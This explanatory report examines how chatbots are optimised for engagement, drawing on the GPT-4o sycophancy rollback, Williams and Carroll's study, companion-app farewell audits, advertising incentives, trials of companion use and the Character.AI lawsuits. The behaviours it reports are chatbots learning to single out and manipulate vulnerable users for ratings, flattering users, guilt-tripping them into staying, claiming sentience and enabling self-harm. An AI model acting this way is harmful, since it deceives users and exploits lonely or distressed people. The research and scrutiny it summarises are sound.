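OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI hadn't asked the testers to look for it and had no test for it that could have blocked the launch. Managers decided to launch based on the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions.

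The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured approval partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped to train the model. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model scores better in both training and the test. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged changes to its ranking by their effect on "meaningful social interactions".

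OpenAI reversed its decision much faster than Facebook did. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

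In its first explanation, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. YouTube had learned much the same thing about clicks. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about a reply when it arrives, but someone who asks about a weak business plan may not find out for months whether the advice was good.

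The episode is strong evidence that training on approval can make a popular chatbot worse, because the evidence comes from the company responsible. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI was trying to keep people on ChatGPT longer. The tests covered usage patterns as well as ratings, but OpenAI hasn't said how much weight it gave to usage patterns.

### Manipulating only the people who respond to it

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to spot because so many people saw it, but training on user approval could also reward behaviour that appears only with certain users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation,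 the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

Suppose an honest reply gets a thumbs-up from 70% of users, while a manipulative one gets it from 95% of vulnerable users but only 30% of the others, who see through it. A chatbot would then get the most approval by manipulating vulnerable users and being honest with everyone else.

| Strategy | Vulnerable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | All users |
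|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 70% | 70.0% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 95% | 30% | 31.3% |
| Manipulative only with the vulnerable | 95% | 70% | 70.5% |

The third strategy in the table wins by half a percentage point. In an A/B test it would look like a small, welcome improvement, and testers who aren't vulnerable would find nothing wrong with the model. Companies that review only average ratings, or a random sample of a few dozen conversations, would probably miss the problem.

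Williams and Carroll tried to reduce manipulation through further safety training and by using a second language model to remove manipulative replies from the training data. These methods helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

The users in this study were simulated, and the researchers decided how they would respond. Real people rate few of the replies they get, and companies combine those ratings with other signals, as OpenAI did. The study therefore shows that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not that it has done so in a chatbot on the market. A chatbot might also win approval by gradually changing what its users want, as some simulated recommender systems learned to do.

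### Features that bring people back

A company can raise engagement with a few paragraphs of instructions and a scoring system, without training the model for it. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added Ani, an animated young woman, to its Grok app. Users who extracted the character's instructions found that xAI had told the model to play a jealous, possessive girlfriend in a codependent relationship. The app also kept an affection score, which rose when the user chatted in ways the character was meant to like. High scores unlocked more sexual content. Whether xAI also trained its models on how long people talk to Ani isn't public.

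The affection score works like the levels in a video game, where the user has to keep playing to get the reward. It also discourages people from switching to a rival, where they would start again from zero. Memory has a similar effect, though it is much more useful in itself. A chatbot that remembers a user's job, family and worries saves them from explaining everything again, which also makes it harder to give up.

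Business Insider reported in July 2025, from leaked documents, that Meta was training customisable chatbots to send users unprompted follow-up messages. A chatbot could send these only within 14 days of a conversation in which the user had sent at least five messages, and it would stop if the user didn't answer the first one. The stated aims included bringing users back and retaining them. This is one of the few cases where a large company's internal documents connect a chatbot's training with retention.

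Some companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, also try to delay the end of a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. On five of them, an average of 37% of the replies to a goodbye used tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The sixth, a well-being app, used none. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies with these tactics led to as much as 14 times more chatting after the goodbye. The increase was explained by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

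An audit of replies can't show whether these farewells come from training like Chai's, from a character's instructions, or from the fiction that language models learn from, in which lovers often beg each other to stay. Training like Chai's could encourage them, because the continuation label counts every goodbye as a failure. Chai's own app had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5%, but its methods may have changed since 2023, and the other companies may have used stronger versions of them. The sixth app shows that a company can build a companion that lets people leave.

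### Subscriptions and advertisements

Most companies don't publish their training objectives, so critics often infer them from how the companies make money. When a chatbot shows advertisements, more use brings in more revenue. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that the price of advertisements in ChatGPT fell from $60 per thousand showings to as low as $25 within ten weeks of their launch in February 2026. At $25, a user who sees 200 advertisements a month instead of 100 brings in $5 instead of $2.50.

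A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $20 however much they use the chatbot, and every extra reply uses computing power that the company has to pay for. In any one month, the most profitable subscriber is one who hardly uses the service. But people cancel subscriptions they don't use, so the company, like Netflix, still has a reason to encourage regular visits.

Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to maximise time spent, but leave the incentive to maximise retention. Retention is a reasonable sign that a program for writing spreadsheets works, but with a companion chatbot it may also be a sign that the user has come to depend on it. xAI first offered Ani, a companion that acts like a possessive girlfriend, to paying subscribers, so a company doesn't need advertisers to build this kind of chatbot.

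### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, notes that Google had said two days earlier that it had no current plans to put advertisements in its Gemini app. ChatGPT's advertisements are labelled and appear below its answers. They are shown to adults on the free version and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month when it launched in the United States. Go subscribers therefore bring in both subscription and advertising revenue. More expensive subscriptions have no advertisements.

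ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By 31 August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October it covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. OpenAI has also made deals with two advertising technology companies, Magnite and PubMatic, to fill unused ad space (The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*).

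ChatGPT's method for choosing advertisements comes almost unchanged from search engines. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click. Advertisers can also ask the system to aim for purchases or other conversions. By August, most campaigns were bidding for clicks or conversions instead of showings, which restores the check that bids provide in search advertising.

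The system has far more information to use than a search engine does. A search for "running shoes" contains only two words, whereas someone talking to ChatGPT may have described their knee injury, their budget and the race they are training for. The auction uses the current conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, some information from their other use of ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one language model reads the conversation and proposes advertisements, and that separate checks assess their relevance and likely engagement before the auction determines the winner and the price.

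OpenAI says advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that the models and code that select the ads are separate from those that write the replies. Critics doubt that this is enough. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust the answers of a model trained to generate advertising revenue. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT in this way.

Running advertisements and answers on separate systems prevents an advertiser's bid from changing an answer directly, but advertising could still affect which version of the model OpenAI releases. If two versions are equally accurate and one leads to more conversations, or to more conversations about shopping, that version will earn more from advertisements, and an A/B test that records usage will show the difference. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that OpenAI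 doesn't optimise for time spent. To check this, outsiders would need the results of the company's A/B tests and the reasons for its launch decisions.

Advertising may also do less to encourage emotional dependence on ChatGPT than critics fear. OpenAI's rules keep advertisements out of conversations about mental health and other sensitive subjects, so a user who spends the evening talking about their loneliness should bring in no advertising revenue. Someone who spends ten minutes asking about hotels in Lisbon is worth more to the company. If advertising does influence ChatGPT's answers, it seems more likely to steer conversations towards things people can buy.

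Chatbot answers and advertisements are already becoming less distinct. In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an advertisement chat with an agent sponsored by the business (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Unlike an ordinary advertisement, which shows everyone the same headline, a sponsored agent can answer each person's doubts. A business that measures sales has a reason to prefer the version of the agent that overcomes the most doubts.

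### Meta's use of AI conversations

On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to select posts and advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and its other platforms. PPC Land reports that more than a billion people were using Meta AI each month, and that the conversations would be added to likes, posts and followed pages as inputs to the recommender systems. A Meta privacy manager, quoted by Fortune (2025), told reporters that somebody who asks about a family holiday, for example, might see more travel videos and hotel advertisements.

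Users couldn't opt out of the change, according to TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*, although it didn't apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about religion, sexuality, politics, health, race or trade union membership for advertisements (iGeeksBlog's *Meta Will Use Your AI Chats To Sell Ads*). The privacy group EPIC objected that conversations with a chatbot are much more sensitive than ordinary behavioural data, because they can reveal people's relationships, mental health and political views. Meta's exclusions answer only part of this objection, because a person can reveal that their marriage is in trouble without mentioning any of the excluded subjects.

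This arrangement gives Meta a reason to want longer and more personal conversations, even if it never shows advertisements in them, because each conversation can improve the advertisements Meta shows elsewhere. No public evidence shows that Meta trains its chatbot to draw personal information out of people.

The conversations could also improve feeds. People tell chatbots when they wish they watched less of something, which a recommender can't learn from likes and watch time. Suppose a man tells Meta AI that he is trying to stop watching videos about sports betting. A system that used only the subjects he mentioned would show him more of these videos, while one that used his stated preference would show him fewer. Meta hasn't published which its recommender would do.

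## What do companion chatbots do to the people who use them?

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used a chatbot as a companion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that many more had used AI to look things up (82%) or to ask for advice (68%). Almost half of the Australians who had a companion called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was medium.

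*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that began with a survey of British adults. In the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support, and 4% did so daily. Most of these people had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used one built for companionship.

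In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were also lonelier. The researchers said they couldn't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects people's social lives, or whether something else explains the link. Suppose that 300 young people divide up like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Use a companion | Don't use one |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 50 | 50 |
| Not lonely | 50 | 150 |

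A companion chatbot that helps people could look harmful in a survey, because lonely people are more likely to try it. For example, if half of a chatbot's 100 users were lonely when they started, and it cured ten of them of their loneliness, 40% of its users would still be lonely. If a quarter of non-users were lonely, the survey would show more loneliness among users, even though the chatbot had reduced it.

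### Relief after a conversation

Experiments have found that talking to a companion chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al.) found that a conversation with a chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People also felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot every day for a week. The main reason seemed to be that they felt heard.

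Users often say that companion chatbots help them. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who turned to chatbots when they were lonely or sad and the support they already had wasn't enough. They valued having somewhere safe to vent, and the conversations mattered to them even though they knew they were talking to a machine. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. A survey of current users leaves out people who gave up on the app, and nobody can check what would have happened to these students without it. But their accounts are at least as direct as those of people who say a chatbot harmed them.

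Other accounts describe both benefits and harms. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. It also describes Replika users who felt intense loss when the company changed the product. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

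There is less evidence that the relief accumulates over several weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

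These results can all be right. If someone's loneliness falls from 50 to 40 during an evening chat and returns to 50 by morning, each conversation helps, but a survey at the end of the month shows no change. The temporary relief is still worth something to a lonely person.

### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the most careful test so far of how a friendly chatbot design affects users over time. The researchers took Llama-3.1-70B, a language model released by Meta, and varied how strongly it tried to form a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking replies included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user's life.

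As a language model processes text, it represents that text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", *v*, a list of numbers that captures the difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies. They then added a multiple of it to the model's own numbers, *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

With *λ* at 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers could therefore vary the behaviour in small steps, and users couldn't easily override it through conversation. A test with 297 people confirmed that higher settings made the model seem more relationship-seeking without making it much less coherent.

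In the main trial, researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether each person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

They separated "liking", the pleasure people get from something, from "wanting", the desire to continue or return to it. The two usually go together, but in addictions people can want something more while enjoying it less. The table compares all the relationship-seeking settings with all the relationship-avoiding ones. The first five differences are in points on scales of 0 to 100:

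| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Gap grew |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Gap shrank |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Measured before and after |

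The warm chatbots were more enjoyable at first, but the novelty wore off, while people gradually came to like the cold ones more. People with the warm chatbots still became more attached and more interested in having an AI companion, but ended the month in no better emotional health. Their social health, which combined loneliness and contact with others, didn't differ significantly either. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health is −0.05 to 0.05, so a harm or benefit as large as the effect of leaving Facebook for six weeks is unlikely. Both groups used a chatbot, so this doesn't show what would have happened without one.

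Enjoyment and attachment peaked at a *λ* of about 0.5, and the warmest chatbot put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a chatbot with a *λ* of 0.28, and that models had become more relationship-seeking each year since 2023. They suggest that this increase happened because developers train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. A company that compared these versions after one session would overestimate how much people would enjoy the warm one by the end of the month.

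The researchers also looked for people whose wanting rose while their liking fell, a possible early sign of dependence. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. Some will have fitted it by chance, so 23% isn't a rate of addiction, but chance should affect every group equally. Among people with warm chatbots, there was one extra case for every 23 people, or roughly 25% instead of 21%, based on the published odds ratio. Among those who had a warm chatbot and also discussed personal matters, there was one extra case for every 11.

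The evidence on "wanting" is the weaker half of this comparison. The researchers measured it mainly by asking how sad people felt when conversations ended. The increase came largely in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and being a little sad to say goodbye isn't a craving. The researchers also set the length and number of conversations, so the trial can't show whether the warm chatbots would have led people to talk for longer.

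Personal conversations didn't improve people's emotional health. After a month, people who discussed their own lives scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than those who discussed politics. This may be because talking about politics helped people, rather than because talking about their problems harmed them. In a separate trial, people who talked to the chatbot only once had about the same emotional health a month later as the group that discussed personal matters every day, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials.

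### Four weeks with ChatGPT

An earlier trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI varied how people talked to ChatGPT instead of how warm it was. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type to it, talk to it with its voice set to neutral, or talk to it with a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

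The effects were small and depended on how much people used the chatbot. At low levels of use, people who used voice were somewhat less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed, but this advantage shrank with heavier use, especially for the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent. Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversations increased reliance, but their comparison was with political conversations and they measured reliance differently.

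The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. This is much weaker evidence than the trial's other results, because the researchers assigned the voice and the subject but people chose how long to use it. Some people may have used ChatGPT more because they were having a bad month. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't test whether using ChatGPT at all made people more or less lonely.

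In an accompanying study, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over three million ChatGPT conversations and found that emotional ones were rare and mostly came from a small group of users. An average over all users could therefore hide large effects on that group.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Users choose how many hours they spend with chatbots, but researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to stop, as they did with Facebook. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They blocked more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in a randomly chosen group and for one day in everyone else.

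The two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, about as much as leaving Facebook improved well-being in 2018. People saw others in person more and felt better supported, but worked no more or less than the control group. Their mood and general well-being didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 of the 625 people answered that survey.

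Most of these people (84%) used ChatGPT most often to get things done, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. After the break, some explained that they had asked friends, family or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. A chatbot can apparently make people slightly lonelier just by being useful, even if it doesn't act like a friend.

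People who said they used AI for more hours a day didn't benefit more from the break, which is evidence against the idea that loneliness rises steadily with time spent. Those with older accounts did benefit more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people. But people aren't very good at estimating their own hours, and the trial accepted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out anybody who felt unable to do without a chatbot.

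Chatbots used for friendship could also displace contact with people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicts less contact with people, which in turn predicts lower well-being. This doesn't rule out the possibility that people with shrinking social lives keep their AI companions for longer.

### Replies to a goodbye

The audit by De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps often answer a goodbye with an emotional appeal. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika and 26.5% on Character.ai. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after only four exchanges, so the appeals didn't depend on a long relationship. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. About 13% of the appeals described physically holding the user back or refusing to let them go.

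A goodbye is also a useful signal to a company that a user is about to leave. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of real conversations on one chatbot and 23% on another, and those who had exchanged more messages were more likely to do so.

To measure the effect of the appeals, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random, and could leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The averages for four of the replies are:

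| Reply | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| The chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| The chatbot needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every appeal kept people talking longer than the neutral goodbye, and the most effective one added about 82 seconds on average. Many people were trying to leave politely. In a sample of those who wrote back, 75% repeated that they were leaving.

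The pleading and grabbing replies would probably drive users away in the long run. The teaser in the second row kept people longest and made them no more likely to quit, so it would win an A/B test even if the test ran for months. However, the participants had first used the chatbot that day, and the experiments didn't measure how such appeals affect someone who hears them every night from a companion they have had for a year.

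### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also keep people coming back by agreeing with them. Training on users' approval can make it sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how sycophancy affects people's judgement. It found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

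They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot was sycophantic became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Approval clearly fails as a proxy for good advice here, because the person rating the advice hears only their own side of the quarrel, and the friend or partner who might have received an apology can't rate it. However, the experiments measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, and some of them may have cooled down and apologised anyway. The "dependence" in the title means a willingness to return, not an inability to stop.

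### Delusional conversations

The most alarming evidence comes from people who developed delusions while talking to chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford, examined 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or made similar breakthroughs, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. One person died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

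A language model labelled the messages and the researchers checked a sample, but the labels are only moderately reliable. The chatbots gave grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Two researchers read and confirmed all 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. After these messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%.

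The study can't estimate how common such delusions are, because its participants volunteered after feeling that a chatbot had harmed them. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. The researchers also left out records without signs of delusion, so the study has no ordinary conversations for comparison. Some of what it counts as sycophancy, such as summarising what the user has just said, is also routine in harmless chats.

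Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to bring it up. Either way, a company that trained its chatbot on conversation length, as Chai did, would reward the romantic messages.

The trials of ordinary users can't rule out this kind of harm. If a chatbot caused a serious delusion in one user in 10,000, the expected number of cases in a trial with 2,000 participants would be 0.2, so there would most likely be none. The same rate among a hundred million users would mean 10,000 cases.

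### Design, time spent and who signs up

The clearest evidence that design affects users comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot. A warmer chatbot makes people more attached to it and more interested in AI companionship. A chatbot that appeals to users to stay after they say goodbye delays their leaving, and a flattering chatbot makes people surer of themselves and readier to return. All of these effects would help a company that wanted more engagement. None of the experiments found that design alone made people lonelier or more depressed, but the longest lasted a month. The evidence that companies chose these designs to raise engagement is weaker than the evidence of what the designs do.

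Claims about heavy use have the weakest support. The MIT and OpenAI trial found that heavy users were worse off, but participants chose their own hours, so it can't show that heavy use was the cause. The study in which people took a break from ChatGPT shows that using AI can increase loneliness, but the effect didn't vary with daily hours. Researchers could test the claims convincingly by paying a random half of existing companion users to cut down, as they have done with phone users.

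Surveys link companion chatbots to loneliness, probably in large part because lonely people are more likely to choose them, and the delusion study's participants were all self-selected. But the chatbots can still do harm, since loneliness can be both a reason for using them and an effect. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes research on a loop in which people take up a companion because they are lonely, then drift further from their friends while using it. A design that has little effect on the average adult in a month-long trial may have a much larger effect on people who are already isolated, who are also the most likely to download it.

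## What limits have been put on engagement in chatbots?

Several companies have promised not to build chatbots that hold people's attention for its own sake, and since 2025 American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots. A company's promise is easiest to check if the company states what it measures, what result would count as failure, and what happens if the chatbot fails.

### What companies say they optimise for

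OpenAI published *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) a few months after it withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

Helping people finish what they came to do would be a much better objective than keeping them talking, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it measures whether they do. Somebody who asks how to word a difficult email and then closes the app may have sent the email or given up. Return visits are much simpler to count, so they could easily become the real objective, as retention was for Chai.

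OpenAI also sets itself "one test" of whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. Two employees could answer differently about the same model, and OpenAI doesn't say what it would do if the answer were no.

In its advertising principles of January 2026, OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent. It could keep that promise and still optimise for return visits or the number of conversations, which would also give it more chances to show advertisements. Communicate reports that in decisions about advertising, OpenAI ranks users' trust first, followed by value to users, value to advertisers and revenue. It would be easier to check whether OpenAI follows this ranking if it published a measure of trust.

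*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values Anthropic wants its chatbot, Claude, to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they add something to their lives and not out of compulsion. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to learn probably does. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

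This standard resembles the "reflective self" in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, and it is more precise than OpenAI's test. But the chatbot still has to guess what a person would endorse, and the constitution includes no measure of how often it guesses correctly. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, object that the constitution's ethical terms are undefined and recommend basing them on human rights law. Anthropic promises to disclose where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution.

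| Statement | Measure | Test | If the chatbot fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Whether people did what they came for (no method given), and return visits | Whether staff would feel reassured | Not stated |
| OpenAI's advertising principles | Time spent, which OpenAI says it doesn't optimise | None | Not stated |
| Anthropic's constitution | None | Whether people would endorse their reliance on reflection | Anthropic promises to disclose it |

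*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, describes safeguards published by Google and Meta, which mostly concern minors. Google prevents its chatbot from simulating intimacy with under-18s, expressing personal needs to them or acting as their companion. Outsiders can check this by opening a teenager's account, so it is more useful than a general statement of good intentions. Meta lets parents turn off its AI characters and see which subjects their children discuss, but this leaves much of the work to parents. By contrast, xAI told its model to play the character Ani as a jealous, codependent girlfriend.

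### Testing for flattery and dependence

In late 2025 Anthropic published sycophancy results for its Claude 4.5 models. One Claude model played out a worrying scenario with the model under test over dozens of exchanges. Another graded the transcript, and staff checked some of the grades. The three new models scored 70–85% lower than an older one, Opus 4.1, for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. These reductions are relative, so an 80% reduction could mean a fall from 50 to 10 or from 5 to 1. The new models also did better than every other leading model Anthropic tested with Petri, a public version of this testing tool. Anthropic built Petri, but other researchers can use it to check the result.

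A harder test used real conversations that users had shared with Anthropic. The new model had to continue a conversation in which an older Claude model might already have responded badly, and it saw the earlier replies as its own. The table shows how often each model changed course appropriately:

| Model | Conversations about suicide, self-harm or mental health struggles | Conversations that may have been sycophantic |
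|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 91% | 10% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 16.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | – | 37% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic didn't select the second set of conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. Even so, Anthropic accepts that its models have much room for improvement. It attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which sometimes felt excessive to users, and it reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. A company that relies on users' immediate reactions will be tempted to make the same choice, because people tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side.

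A chatbot could also pass a sycophancy test and still make people dependent on it, for example by always having one more interesting thing to say. Sycophancy and dependence may be related, though. JCOTS cites an experiment with 3,000 people in which those who received uncritical affirmation from a chatbot later found conversations with other people more effortful and less satisfying. Simulated conversations can't detect this change because it happens to the user over time. To measure reliance directly, companies would need to follow real users for weeks, as Kirk and colleagues did.

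OpenAI says it has changed how it uses feedback, and is working on measuring usefulness over the long term as well as whether people liked an answer. It has worked with more than 90 physicians on criteria for judging long conversations, and is developing tools to detect emotional distress.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT. During a long session, OpenAI asks users whether this is a good time for a break and gives them two buttons, one labelled "Keep chatting". OpenAI said it would adjust the reminders until they felt "natural and helpful", but that doesn't measure whether people take breaks. It could test this by withholding the reminders from a random group of users and comparing how long both groups use ChatGPT.

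Independent tests have looked more at safety in a crisis than at engagement. In one study cited by JCOTS, researchers posed as teenagers in trouble on 25 chatbots. General chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion chatbots 22% of the time. This low rate is a serious failing in products that people use for emotional support. However, a chatbot that gives every suicidal teenager the right helpline number may still try to prolong its conversations with other teenagers.

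### Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people chat with fictional characters, was one of the best-known companion services. Its two founders had left Google in 2021. In August 2024 Google rehired them and licensed some of the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after talking to one of Character.AI's chatbots. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death. Google said it had not been involved in developing Character.AI's products. Other families brought similar cases.

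In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day, according to MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025). This is one of the strictest limits any chatbot company has adopted, but it doesn't change what the chatbots do to keep adults talking.

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that the defendants had agreed to settle Garcia's case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they settled four others as well. The court then dismissed Garcia's case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so it never decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death. Kentucky sued the same month, alleging that Character.AI used addictive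 design to hook minors. Pennsylvania sued in May, alleging that a character had presented itself as a psychiatrist.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It told the court that high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators had left it unable to support its business in its present form (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Safety rules should not be blamed for the company's failure, because by its own account the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

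*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI had conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed the day before Character.AI selected it. Its initial offer of $10 million placed no limits on how it could use or resell the data. Forty-two attorneys general objected, partly because users had told the chatbots about self-harm and eating disorders. Such records also have commercial value, since Chai trained its reward models on similar data.

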